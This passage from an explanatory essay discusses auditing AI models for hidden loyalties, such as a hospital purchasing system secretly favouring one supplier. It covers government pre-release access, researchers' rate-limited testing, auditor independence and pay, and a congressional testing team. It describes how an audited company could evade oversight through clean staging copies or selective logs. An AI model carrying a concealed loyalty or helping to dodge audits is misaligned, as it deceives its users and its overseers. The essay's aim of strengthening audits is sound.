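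Federal agencies may also examine some models before release. An executive order of June 2, 2026, asks developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order applies only to models above a classified threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An agency that sees a model before release can't see the scaffolds that other firms will later build around it. In September, a group of AI policy advocates asked the White House to publish the framework behind the reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

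### Researchers without permission

Researchers without a contract or a legal right of access have to work as ordinary users. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict browser automation, even for research. To limit the burden on the chatbot companies, they sent at most 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that rate, 500 runs would take about ten hours, so speed would be less of an obstacle to a purchasing audit than the risk of losing the accounts or being sued.

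Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbors to protect researchers who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practices. They also want an accreditation program for auditors. Accreditation might persuade companies to grant more access, but it would not oblige them to, and companies could use it as a reason to refuse anyone without it.

### When the suspect controls the access

If the software company favors A, it can delay an audit, prepare a clean staging copy, or choose which logs to provide. The auditor should therefore start with the tests that need no permission, because asking for code or logs reveals the audit. The results also help check what the company provides later. Suppose the auditor places 500 orders from ordinary accounts and then receives the supposedly full logs. If the company had deleted a random 1% of orders, the chance that at least one test order was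 missing would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. This check would not catch a company that deleted only messages to A's sales desk, unless other evidence, such as a planted secret, showed that a test order had led to such a message.

Paying for the audit can also give the suspect influence over it. An auditor hired by the software company may worry about losing future work, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, avoid relying heavily on one client, and wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. The researchers think this limit may have to be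 higher for frontier AI because there are so few companies. From AAL-3 upward, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

The hospitals avoid part of this problem if they pay for the audit themselves. But supplier A might also have an ally in the hospitals' purchasing department, who could warn the software company or narrow the audit's scope. It would be safer for the auditor to report to the hospitals' board and tell the purchasing department only what the tests require.

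Dillingham and colleagues describe the same conflict at the level of a national government. The US executive branch both tests and buys leading models. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers worth up to $200 million each. The executive branch also controls export licenses and can bring antitrust cases. It therefore has good reason to look for loyalties to a foreign state or a developer, but little reason to look for a loyalty to its own officials. Dillingham and colleagues add that it wouldn't have to order such a loyalty, because a company might create one in the hope of winning a contract, though they offer no evidence that any company has done so.

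They propose a technical team under Congress with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. Until one exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions, since many officials use the same products as the public. Those tests would miss a loyalty that exists only in a government's private version or its scaffold. A team that answered to Congress might also be slow to look for a loyalty to congressional leaders. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues call for several independently selected audit teams with no shared dependencies, so that no single institution controls all of them.
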